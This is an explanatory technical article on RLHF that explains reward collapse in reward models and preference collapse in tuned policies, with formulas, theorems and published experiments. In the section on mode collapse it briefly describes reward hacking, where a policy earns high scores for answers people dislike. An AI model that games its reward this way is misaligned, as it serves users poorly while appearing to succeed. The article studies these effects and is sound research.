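# Reward collapse and preference collapse in reinforcement learning from human feedback

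## How language models are trained on human rankings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a scoring model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that get high scores. According to two results from 2023 and 2024, this procedure can lose information about what people prefer. In *reward collapse*, the scoring model ends up giving every question the same spread of scores, whether the question has one right answer or a dozen reasonable ones. In *preference collapse*, the language model almost never gives certain answers that a substantial share of people would have picked.

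RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, and in early 2023 most of the interest in tuning chatbots was in RLHF. It is now one of three kinds of training that follow pretraining, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. RLHF is used for qualities that a program can't easily check, such as tone, format and people's subtler preferences.

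### Supervised tuning and the reward model

A pretrained language model mostly just continues text. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because it is extending a pattern of questions. Supervised tuning, the first step of RLHF, corrects this by training the model to imitate example answers. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for this step. The tuned model then usually serves as the *reference model*, which stays fixed and is used to measure how far later training moves the model from it.

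In the second step, developers sample pairs of responses from the tuned model and ask people, called labellers, which response in each pair is better. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced preference collapse, uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with "I would suggest coffee" and "I would suggest tea" as two possible responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer the coffee response and 40% the tea response. A *reward model* turns such judgements into numbers. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for a prompt and response together.

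Getting from judgements to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It says that the share of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$\text{share preferring } y_1 \text{ to } y_2 \;=\; \sigma(r_1 - r_2) \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_2 - r_1}}$$

Here $r_1$ is short for $r(x, y_1)$, the reward of response $y_1$ to prompt $x$, and $r_2$ is the reward of $y_2$ to the same prompt. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give an even split. For the drinks the formula has to come out at 0.6, which fixes the reward gap:

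$$r(\text{coffee}) - r(\text{tea}) = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Scores of 0.41 and 0 satisfy this, and so do 100.41 and 100, because only the difference between the scores matters. A 90/10 split would need a difference of about 2.20, and a 99/1 split would need about 4.60.

The training data consist of single comparisons, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and do not include the 60% figure. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. For one labeller who picked coffee, a gap of 0.41 between the scores gives a loss of 0.51, a gap of 3 gives 0.05, and a gap of 5 gives less than 0.01. A single comparison records which answer is better but not by how much, and because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, no finite gap is best.

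Suppose that sixty of a hundred labellers picked coffee and forty picked tea. As coffee's reward rises above tea's, the loss from the forty grows and the loss from the sixty shrinks. The total loss is lowest where $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.6$, which again gives a gap of 0.41. Disagreement over the same pair therefore sets the scale of the rewards. If a dataset holds only one labeller's ranking for each prompt, the size of the gap depends on how training proceeds and on what the reward model learns from similar prompts. Reward collapse arises from this lack of evidence about the size of the gap.

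Some projects also ask labellers how strongly they prefer an answer. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard these ratings and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the ratings for Llama 2, subtracting a margin based on them from the score gap in the loss, but removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

Labellers often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early projects in which labellers agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. The disagreement may not all reflect differences in taste. A reward gap of 0.41 fits a population in which 60% of people always want coffee, but it fits equally well one in which each person picks coffee 60% of the time. The comparisons cannot distinguish these cases unless someone records who made each choice.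 The distinction matters when discussing minority preferences, because only the first population contains a minority.

### Tuning the policy against the reward model

The third step returns to the language model, which in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning is now the *policy*. The notation $\pi(y \mid x)$ stands for the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy generates responses to a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses with high scores. The quantity to maximise is

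$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance as the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and reference model agree, and large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model would almost never give.

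Suppose the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often, and the rewards are 0.41 for coffee and 0 for tea. A policy that always suggests coffee gets an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.20 for the even split. Its KL divergence from the reference is log 2, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.07, so always suggesting coffee scores 0.34, still above the even split's 0.20. With $\beta = 1$, its score is negative and the even split scores higher. The mixture that scores highest at a given $\beta$ has an exact formula, which implies preference collapse.

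The usual reason for restraining the policy is that the reward model only approximates human judgement. Optimising hard enough for its scores makes the policy drift towards responses that score well for bad reasons. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than plainer ones, and repetitions of rare words that score highly only because of quirks in reward-model training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the same justification. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty is meant to limit drift in the model's language and the forgetting of earlier skills.

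Korbak and colleagues offer a different reason for the KL penalty, one that bears more directly on the collapses. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, even if the reward model is perfect. Xiao and colleagues make the same point with a 51/49 split in preferences, where the policy would always give the majority's preferred response. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty preserves the language model as a distribution over possible answers. Xiao and colleagues agree that the objective needs an extra term but think the KL penalty is the wrong one.

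The KL penalty is still the standard choice. Lambert's book (September 2026 version) describes it as the most popular way to restrain the policy and says that most RLHF implementations use it. Shah and colleagues (December 2025) call it ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) mentions exceptions only outside RLHF, where some recent methods for training on checkable problems omit the penalty so that the model can move further from its starting point.

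Training software estimates the KL divergence in the penalty from samples, because computing it over all possible texts is infeasible. Shah and colleagues examined four common ways of implementing the penalty and found that three of them, on average, update the model in a different direction from the one the objective requires. In one of those three, the penalty has no effect on the average update. Their experiments used mathematical and general reasoning tasks rather than human preferences, but the algebra does not depend on the source of the reward. Training may therefore not reach the policy that theorems identify as best under this objective.

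### Where each collapse happens

Reward collapse happens in the second step. A good reward model produces different spreads of scores for different prompts. "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, so "Paris" should score far above "Lyon", while the scores for the two drinks should differ by only 0.41. A collapsed reward model gives both prompts the same pattern of scores. According to a 2023 theorem, this happens because the training objective does not depend on the prompt. The effect appears late in training. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting, so it is unclear how many real reward models are trained long enough to collapse.

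Preference collapse arises in the third step. Even if the reward model is faultless and scores the drinks exactly 0.41 apart, the policy may still suggest coffee 99 times in a hundred. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias persists with an "oracle" reward model, one that fully represents human preferences, so errors in the second step are not needed to explain it. The bias can also occur without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that tunes the policy directly on the comparisons. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and RLHF share the same best policy, which vastly over-represents the majority when people's preferences conflict.

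Reward collapse can happen without preference collapse. Suppose the reward model scores the drinks as far apart as the capitals. A large $\beta$ still keeps the policy close to its reference model, so if that model suggested tea half the time, the policy will suggest tea at a rate that is wrong but nowhere near zero. Reward collapse also does not inherently disfavor minorities, because using one pattern of scores for every prompt will exaggerate the majority's lead on some questions and understate a real consensus on others.

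### Mode collapse, reward hacking and another "reward collapse"

Researchers often complain that tuned models repeat themselves. A loss of variety in a model's outputs, whatever the cause, is usually called *mode collapse*, though definitions differ in detail. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the term for a policy that concentrates on a few high-reward responses and suppresses equally valid ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses it when a model's outputs resemble one another more than the texts in a target set do. By that measure, mode collapse is not inevitable, because some models' outputs are more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset. Supervised tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too low or too high.

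Neither definition refers to how many people hold each preference, so mode collapse and preference collapse can each occur without the other. A model that recommends coffee in a hundred different phrasings has varied output but never recommends tea, even though some people prefer it. If 60% of people prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, a model that repeats one coffee sentence 60% of the time and one tea sentence the other 40% has little variety but matches the population's preferences exactly.

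Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* describes its result about majorities as mode collapse, although the result is close to what Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Korbak and colleagues use "distribution collapse" for the unpenalised case. Matrenok and colleagues use "sharpening" for the concentration of probability on solutions that were already readily available. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gathers reports of reduced variety across RLHF and related training, and attributes the reduction to maximising average reward. Such reports make preference collapse more plausible, but establishing it also requires some measure of what people wanted.

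*Reward hacking* occurs when the policy gets high scores for responses that people don't actually like, and the KL penalty is meant to limit it. Reward hacking requires an error in the reward model, whereas a policy can learn to always suggest coffee even if the reward model is accurate, because most people in the example do prefer coffee. Korbak and colleagues make this distinction and add that reward hacking can worsen the collapse onto a few answers. Reward collapse is also distinct from reward hacking, since it can be complete before any policy has trained against the reward model.

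Recent papers on reasoning models also use "reward collapse" for an unrelated problem, the failure of a model's performance during training. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) study models that are rewarded for solving mathematics problems briefly, without any use of human rankings. They apply the term when accuracy and answer length suddenly drop together. In one run with a very slight penalty tied to the length of wrong answers, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8% and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 901.

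## Reward collapse and prompt-dependent training

Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) predicted reward collapse from theory before anyone observed it. In *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, they derived how a reward model would behave if it fitted its rankings perfectly, then trained reward models to test the prediction. Their October 2025 revision includes a sharper theorem and an experiment on a larger network.

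### Why every prompt gets the same scores

In their setting, a labeller ranks $n$ responses to each prompt. Write $r_1$ for the score of the best-ranked response and $r_n$ for the score of the worst. Training maximises

$$\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{1 \le i < j \le n} U(r_i - r_j), \qquad 0 \le r_1, \dots, r_n \le 1.$$

The utility function $U$ assigns a value to the reward gap between a better and a worse response. The log-sigmoid utility, $U(z) = \log \sigma(z)$, gives the usual Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed.

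The inner sum differs between prompts only in which response takes which place in the ranking. Five ranked answers to "What is the capital of France?" therefore give the same maximisation problem as five ranked answers to "Please suggest a drink". A network flexible enough to set each prompt's scores independently will give both sets of answers the same five scores.

With $U(z) = z$ and five responses, the inner sum comes to $4r_1 + 2r_2 - 2r_4 - 4r_5$. The best scores are therefore 1, 1, anything, 0, 0, since the third score cancels out. Other utilities give other lists:

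| $U(z)$ | Best five scores | With very many responses |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1, 1, anything, 0, 0 | half at 1, half at 0 |
| $\log \sigma(z)$ | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | at least 35% at each end |
| $\log z$ | 1, 0.83, 0.5, 0.17, 0 | denser towards the ends |
| $-1/z$ | 1, 0.77, 0.5, 0.23, 0 | uniform |

The scores are like electric charges on a rod, repelling one another with a force equal to the slope of $U$. For $U(z) = -1/z$, this is Coulomb's law, and the question of where the charges settle goes back to Maxwell. The force is very strong at short range, so the charges spread out almost evenly. For $U(z) = z$, the force is the same at every distance, so each charge moves to the end that most of the others push it towards.

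Song and colleagues give the exact distribution that the scores approach as $n$ grows. If $U(z) = z^\gamma$ with $0 < \gamma < 1$, it is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $(1-\gamma)/2$. Its density is proportional to $[x(1-x)]^{-(1+\gamma)/2}$, so the scores concentrate near 0 and 1, more strongly as $\gamma$ grows. If $U(z) = -z^{-\gamma}$ with $0 < \gamma \le 1$, both parameters are $(1+\gamma)/2$, so $\gamma = 1$ gives the uniform distribution. The logarithm falls between the two families, with both parameters equal to $1/2$.

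Log-sigmoid behaves differently, because its slope is finite at zero and still positive at one. Theorem 4 covers any strictly increasing, concave $U$ of this kind. Raising the reward of the response ranked $k$-th lowers the objective at a rate of at most $U'(0)$ for each of the $k-1$ responses above it, and increases the objective at a rate of at least $U'(1)$ for each of the $n-k$ below. For small enough $k$, the gain exceeds the loss at every reward value, so the optimal reward is exactly 1. The share of responses with rewards at each end of the range, 0 and 1, is at least $1/(\kappa+1)$, where $\kappa = U'(0)/U'(1)$. For $\log\sigma(z)$, $\kappa$ is about 1.86, so the share at each end is at least about 35%.

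Real networks never reach the exact maximum, and Theorem 1 deals with near misses. It assumes that $U$ is increasing and strongly concave, meaning that its slope falls at a rate of at least some $\mu > 0$ everywhere. Let $M$ be the largest possible value of the inner sum and $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_n$ the scores that achieve it. If the total over $N$ training prompts is at least $NM - \mu n \varepsilon^2/2$, then every training prompt $x$ has a constant $c(x)$ such that

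$$|\,r(x, y_i) - \hat r_i - c(x)\,| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every response } y_i.$$

No prompt can exceed $M$, so no prompt's shortfall can be larger than the whole dataset's. By strong concavity, a small shortfall implies that the prompt's scores are close to $\hat r$. The constant allows all of a prompt's scores to shift together. When scores must stay between 0 and 1, the constant can't exceed $\varepsilon$, because $\hat r$ already spans that interval.

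The condition is strict. For log-sigmoid and 128 prompts with five responses each, the best possible total is about −581. To guarantee that every score is accurate to within 0.1, the theorem requires the network's total to be within 0.005 of that maximum. The margin is this small because a single prompt could account for the entire shortfall. If the shortfall were spread evenly over the prompts, a total about 0.6 below the maximum would be enough.

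### Choosing the utility by prompt

Responses to a closed-ended prompt, such as a factual question, should receive scores near the two extremes, while responses to an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a short story, should receive scores across the whole range. Rankings don't capture this difference, because they place Paris above Lyon as the capital of France in the same way they place one story above a slightly weaker one.

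Song and colleagues propose choosing $U$ according to the type of prompt. For closed-ended prompts they use $U(z) = z$, which drives scores to the two ends of the range, and for open-ended prompts they use $U(z) = -1/z$, which spaces them out. Practitioners can choose other functions.

Prompt-dependent training requires deciding which prompts are open-ended. One suggestion is that labellers rate each prompt's open-endedness from −1 to 1 while they rank the responses. Another is to sample responses automatically and call the prompt open-ended if they vary a lot. The automatic method looks fragile to the extent that a model guessing at a hard factual question also gives varied answers. Song and colleagues tested neither method and treat the choice as an open problem.

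Even when a prompt is labelled correctly, the utility $U$ sets only the overall shape of the scores and cannot represent how many answers are correct. If only one of five answers names the right capital, the scores should be 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. No strictly increasing and strictly concave $U$ can produce them, because its optimal scores are symmetric about 0.5. The linear utility $U(z) = z$ also fails, since it gives the best-ranked wrong answer a score of 1. Song and colleagues suggest for future work that labellers rank only the acceptable responses and ignore the rest, which might help.

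### The two experiments

The more realistic experiment used GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a public dataset of ranked answers from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. Song and colleagues took 128 prompts with exactly five answers each, which gave ten pairs per prompt, and trained the model for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The distribution of scores grew steadily more concentrated during training, as the theory predicts. But 1,280 comparisons are very few for a network of this size, and it could easily have memorised them in ten passes.

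StackExchange has no true scores, so this experiment can't show what the right distribution would have been. Song and colleagues therefore built an artificial task in which the true reward of an answer is its length in words. They took questions from LongForm, a dataset with long answers, and cut each answer to eight different lengths. The lengths were spread almost evenly from 10 to 80 words for questions randomly labelled open-ended, and clustered around 30 and 60 words for the others. A sentence added to each prompt indicated the question's type. For the reward model, they used DeBERTa V3, a network for analysing text, which they trained on 8,192 questions and tested on 16.

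With a fixed utility, the two kinds of question ended up with nearly the same scores. The utility $z$ polarised both sets of scores, and $-1/z$ spread both out evenly. The log-sigmoid run used a steeper version, $\log\sigma(4z)$, and gave flat stretches at the top two and bottom two of the eight scores. Each stretch covers 25% of the scores, well above the minimum of about 3.5% at each end that Theorem 4 implies for this version. When the utility depended on the prompt, the two distributions separated during training as intended.

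The same pattern appeared on the 16 test questions, even though Theorem 1 covers only the responses in the training set. However, the test questions were constructed in the same artificial way as the training questions, with the same sentence stating the type. The experiment shows that the fix works when somebody already knows the type of every prompt and there are only two types.

### How far real training is from the theorem

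The theorem applies only when the reward model fits its training data almost perfectly, and developers mostly stop training well before that. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single epoch and found that further epochs quickly overfitted it, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model for businesses, describes reward models that memorised so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. This loss of accuracy is a different failure from identical score distributions, but it kept training short. Cohere trained in two stages on separate data, with about 4 million comparisons in the first and about 350,000 better ones in the second.

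Training reward models for a single epoch is no longer a firm rule. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) call one epoch standard practice, yet they trained eight of the eighteen best models in their comparison for two. The evidence on overfitting is mixed. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), accuracy on the training data kept rising after the first epoch, while accuracy on test data stalled and then fell slightly. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports little loss of accuracy even at five epochs, although the reward models it used were usually trained for one or two. Its StackExchange training set had 100,000 examples. All of these setups are very different from training for ten epochs on 128 prompts.

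Song and colleagues accept that early stopping avoids reward collapse, but object that the stopping point is somewhat arbitrary and that the model may miss other important features. They also call their own method superior, though their experiments only compare utility functions with one another, not with a model stopped early.

There is a deeper reason to doubt that early stopping cures reward collapse. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses a simple case in which each response has its own adjustable score and all scores start equal. After one training step, the gap between two responses is proportional to the difference in their net wins (comparisons won minus comparisons lost). One full ranking of five responses gives net wins of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, whatever the prompt, so here every prompt has the same evenly spaced scores after the first step. If an early-stopped network does better,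 the improvement must come from its pretraining or from training on other prompts, because the ranking provides no further information.

Theorem 1 also requires bounded scores, but in ordinary training reward models can usually output any real number. Without a bound, widening the gaps between scores always improves the log-sigmoid objective for a single ranking, so the fixed list $\hat r$ does not exist. The bound also conflicts with the Bradley–Terry interpretation of the scores, because a maximum gap of 1 would mean that no more than about 73% of people are ever predicted to agree about a pair.

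The theorem also assumes one fixed ranking per prompt. InstructGPT's data came close to this, since labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt and OpenAI dropped the ties. Disagreement among labellers, like the 60/40 split over the drinks, and records of how strong a preference is both break this assumption. For example, Cohere's second stage trained on graded targets, including 0.5 for pairs known to be tied and 0.999 for the most trustworthy preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these targets correspond to reward gaps of 0 and about 6.9.

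### Scores from working reward models

If reward collapse were common, published reward models should show similar spreads of scores on very different prompts. The few relevant measurements mostly suggest that the spreads differ.

The most direct evidence on reward collapse comes from *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, scored 100 responses to each of ten random test prompts, and plotted the scores against their ranks. Evenly spread scores would have formed a straight line, but the scores for most prompts departed from it, by amounts that varied by prompt. Ten prompts is a small sample, but a fully collapsed model would have produced the same curve for all of them.

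Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) offer indirect support in *AdaBoN*. They studied a method that samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. They estimated each prompt's reward distribution from a few samples, then used the estimates to divide the remaining samples among prompts. In tests on 12 pairings of language model and reward model, this beat dividing the samples equally, which would be hard to explain if every prompt had the same distribution. However, the differences between distributions could come partly from the language models, since some prompts elicit more varied responses than others.

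RewardBench 2 includes 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers. Evenly spaced scores would generally not leave a large enough margin. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained on ordinary comparisons scored 88.3 out of 100 on this subset.

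*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes score distributions with two peaks on individual prompts for all three reward models it used, which hints that the distributions share a shape across prompts. It illustrates this with nine school mathematics problems and 1,024 responses to each. The suspected cause is the Bradley–Terry objective, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. But answers to mathematics problems are right or wrong, so an accurate reward model would also produce two peaks, and open-ended prompts would be a better test.

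Theorem 1 includes the constant $c(x)$ because comparisons within a prompt do not determine the prompt's average score. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that in six released reward models, 34% to 64% of the variation in scores lay between prompts, compared with roughly none in human ratings of the same data. So average scores vary too much from prompt to prompt, if anything. This is harmless when tuning a policy, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change which policy is best. It matters when developers use scores to pick training data from many prompts.

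It is also unclear whether identical spreads are always bad. Balashankar and colleagues deliberately impose them by replacing each response's score with the share of the reference model's responses that it outscores, which makes the distribution uniform on [0, 1] for every prompt. Policies tuned on these scores won more often against the reference model on helpfulness and harmlessness than policies tuned with rival methods, and did about as well on summarisation. This suggests that a reward model with one spread for all prompts need not produce a worse policy, although win rates do not measure how much better a response is, so they may miss whatever the original spread contributed.

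### Effects on the policy, and on people

Song and colleagues did not tune a language model on collapsed rewards, so the effect on a policy has to be inferred from the objective in the previous section. With two responses per prompt and scores confined to [0, 1], collapse gives every prompt a reward gap of 1. For the drinks, where the gap should be 0.41, this has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by about 2.5. For a question on which 99% of people agree, where the gap should be 4.60, it has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 4.6. Collapse would thus make the policy favor the preferred response too strongly on some prompts and too weakly on others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) provides separate evidence that the spread of scores affects tuning. In its experiments, the variance of a reward model's scores correlated strongly with the increase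 in the policy's reward, while accuracy alone did not predict that increase.

Song and colleagues suspect that reward collapse contributes to GPT-4's poor calibration after RLHF (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) and to the loss of diversity in tuned models. They could not test this without access to GPT-4 and far more computing power. Even without a fault in the reward model, diversity could be lost through the policy bias that Xiao and colleagues describe or, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), through reward maximisation itself.

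The paper addresses differences between prompts, not between groups of people. Song and colleagues describe open-ended prompts as ones whose answers depend on the user's background, but the training data contain only one ranking for each prompt. If that ranking puts tea last of five drinks, switching to $-1/z$ spaces the other drinks' scores more evenly, but tea still scores 0, however many people would have ranked it first.

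## Preference collapse and preference matching

Preference collapse follows from a formula. For any prompt, the policy that scores highest on the KL-penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy affects only the second term, which is never positive and reaches zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

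### Two distortions in the best policy

The formula is easier to read as odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between the drinks corresponds to people's odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The best policy therefore suggests coffee over tea with odds of

$$\text{(reference model's odds)} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

With an even reference model and $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces the 60/40 split. Otherwise, barring a lucky cancellation, it doesn't. The table gives the share of the time that the best policy suggests coffee:

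| | Reference says coffee 10% | Reference says coffee 50% | Reference says coffee 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

The top row shows reference bias. The policy inherits the reference model's existing bias between the drinks, which can favour either the majority's choice or the minority's. The middle column shows sharpening, where dividing the rewards by a small $\beta$ raises the odds in people's preferences to a high power. This always favours the majority.

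Xiao and colleagues focus mainly on reference bias. They discuss sharpening in an appendix, noting that at $\beta = 0.1$ a 70% majority ends up with more than 99% of the probability. But they suggest that $\beta$ may also correct a badly scaled reward model, in which case its effect would be minor. A small $\beta$ helps only if the reward gaps are too narrow. A reward model that has overfitted its comparisons usually has gaps that are too wide, and would need a $\beta$ above 1.

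*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* emphasizes sharpening, in which the model exaggerates the majority preference, because RLHF and DPO projects typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, an 80/20 split among people becomes a split of 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the model's outputs.

Which distortion matters more depends on how divided people are. With a 51/49 split, an even reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, sharpening raises the probability of the majority's answer to only 60%. If the reference model instead gives that answer 10% of the time, the policy gives it 14% of the time, so reference bias dominates here even at a small $\beta$.

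Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work out when the reference model makes the trained model favour the less preferred answer. In the drinks example at $\beta = 1$, the trained model stops favouring coffee once the reference model suggests it less than 40% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold falls to 1.7%. They report that the reference model outweighed the reward in 45.5% of cases. Length probably explains some of these cases, since longer texts tend to have a lower probability whatever their content.

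Complete collapse, with 0% for one answer and 100% for the other, requires a reference probability of exactly zero. Language models give almost any text some probability, so near-collapse is more realistic. If coffee has a probability of 1% under the reference model, its probability under the best policy at $\beta = 1$ is only 1.5%, even though 60% of people prefer it.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

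Xiao and colleagues attribute the bias to the KL penalty because it brings the reference model into the objective. Even with a perfect reward model, replacing the KL divergence with another member of its family of distance measures, the *f-divergences*, doesn't remove the bias, because the best policy still contains the reference probability as a factor. The substitutes are arguably worse, since the KL penalty gives the right split when the reference model gives every response the same probability and $\beta = 1$, while other f-divergences generally don't.

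Other researchers attribute the collapse to reward maximisation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a simple policy with one adjustable score per outcome, trained by small steps that increase the average reward. In the drinks example, its theorem implies that the logarithm of coffee's odds grows at a rate of $2p(1-p) \times 0.41$, where $p$ is coffee's current share. This rate is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so coffee's share moves towards 100% from any starting point in that range. On this account, the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure", and adding it makes the process stop at the optimum above.

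*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and presents the penalty as a safeguard against mode collapse. It proves that every response with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. This is correct but weak, since the minority's 0.0001% in the 80/20 example is also nonzero.

A related argument concerns the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. RLHF uses the "reverse" form. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which concerns reasoning tasks, argues that this form makes training settle on the first successful solution, and approximates the forward form instead. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find that direction matters less than the strength of the penalty and the size of reward differences relative to reference probabilities. Under common settings,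 such as a weak penalty, the best policy under either form tends to be concentrated in one place, so a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably.

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the KL penalty with. Removing the penalty would end the reference model's influence but give coffee a probability of 100%, so the penalty both causes reference bias and limits sharpening. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* criticizes the penalty more precisely, for using a single coefficient, $\beta$, to weight two terms. One term rewards entropy (the spread of the policy's answers), and the other rewards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. A developer who lowers $\beta$ so that human judgements can override the reference model therefore also weakens the term that keeps the answers varied.

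The meaning of "preference collapse" has also become less clear. A 2026 survey defines it as what happens when training omits the KL term. Xiao and colleagues prove that result but call it almost trivial, and their main claim concerns training that includes the KL term.

### Deriving a regulariser that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to work backwards from the policy they want. A *preference-matching* policy gives response $y_i$ the probability

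$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

which for two drinks is the Bradley–Terry share. They ask for it only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste, not on those with a single correct answer.

Suppose that training maximises $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + R(\pi_i))$ for some unknown regulariser $R$, with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, a small change in any one $\pi_i$ must bring the same gain as a change in any other, so

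$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}.$$

For a matching policy, $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant}.$$

The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating both sides and dividing by $\pi$ leaves

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

Neither constant affects which policy is optimal, because the policy's average of $C_1$ is just $C_1$, and its average of $C_2/\pi$ is $C_2$ times the number of possible responses. The remaining term, $-\log \pi$, averages to the policy's entropy, so preference matching means maximising average reward plus entropy. Standard RLHF has the same objective when $\beta = 1$ and the reference model assigns equal probability to all responses.

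Entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning, but developers usually tune their weight to improve performance. For preference matching, the weight has to be exactly 1, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of the rewards. The guarantee therefore depends on the reward model getting that scale right. If it scores coffee 3 points above the other drink, a perfectly matching policy suggests coffee 95% of the time, whatever share of people actually prefer it.

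The May 2024 version of the paper also offers a regulariser for preference models other than Bradley–Terry, but one step in the proof holds only for exponentials. If people chose between two responses in proportion to their rewards, and those rewards were 1 and 3, the policy should choose the second response 75% of the time. The policy that maximises the proposed objective instead chooses it every time.

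### Unreadable text and the conditional version

Plain preference matching worked badly on real text. The clearest sign was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, had a perplexity of about 2,344 after plain matching, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose much less, from 5.48 to 7.15, but one of its sample outputs was largely the word "thank" repeated.

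Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of possible responses. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. If sensible writing offers about seven choices per token, only about $10^{85}$ of those texts are sensible. The entropy term rewards spreading probability over all possible texts, including gibberish. To keep gibberish rare, the reward model would have to score it almost 900 points below sensible text, whereas the gap between the two drinks is only 0.41. Reward models aren't trained on comparisons that would teach them to do this. Llama's milder symptoms may only mean that its training ended far from the optimum.

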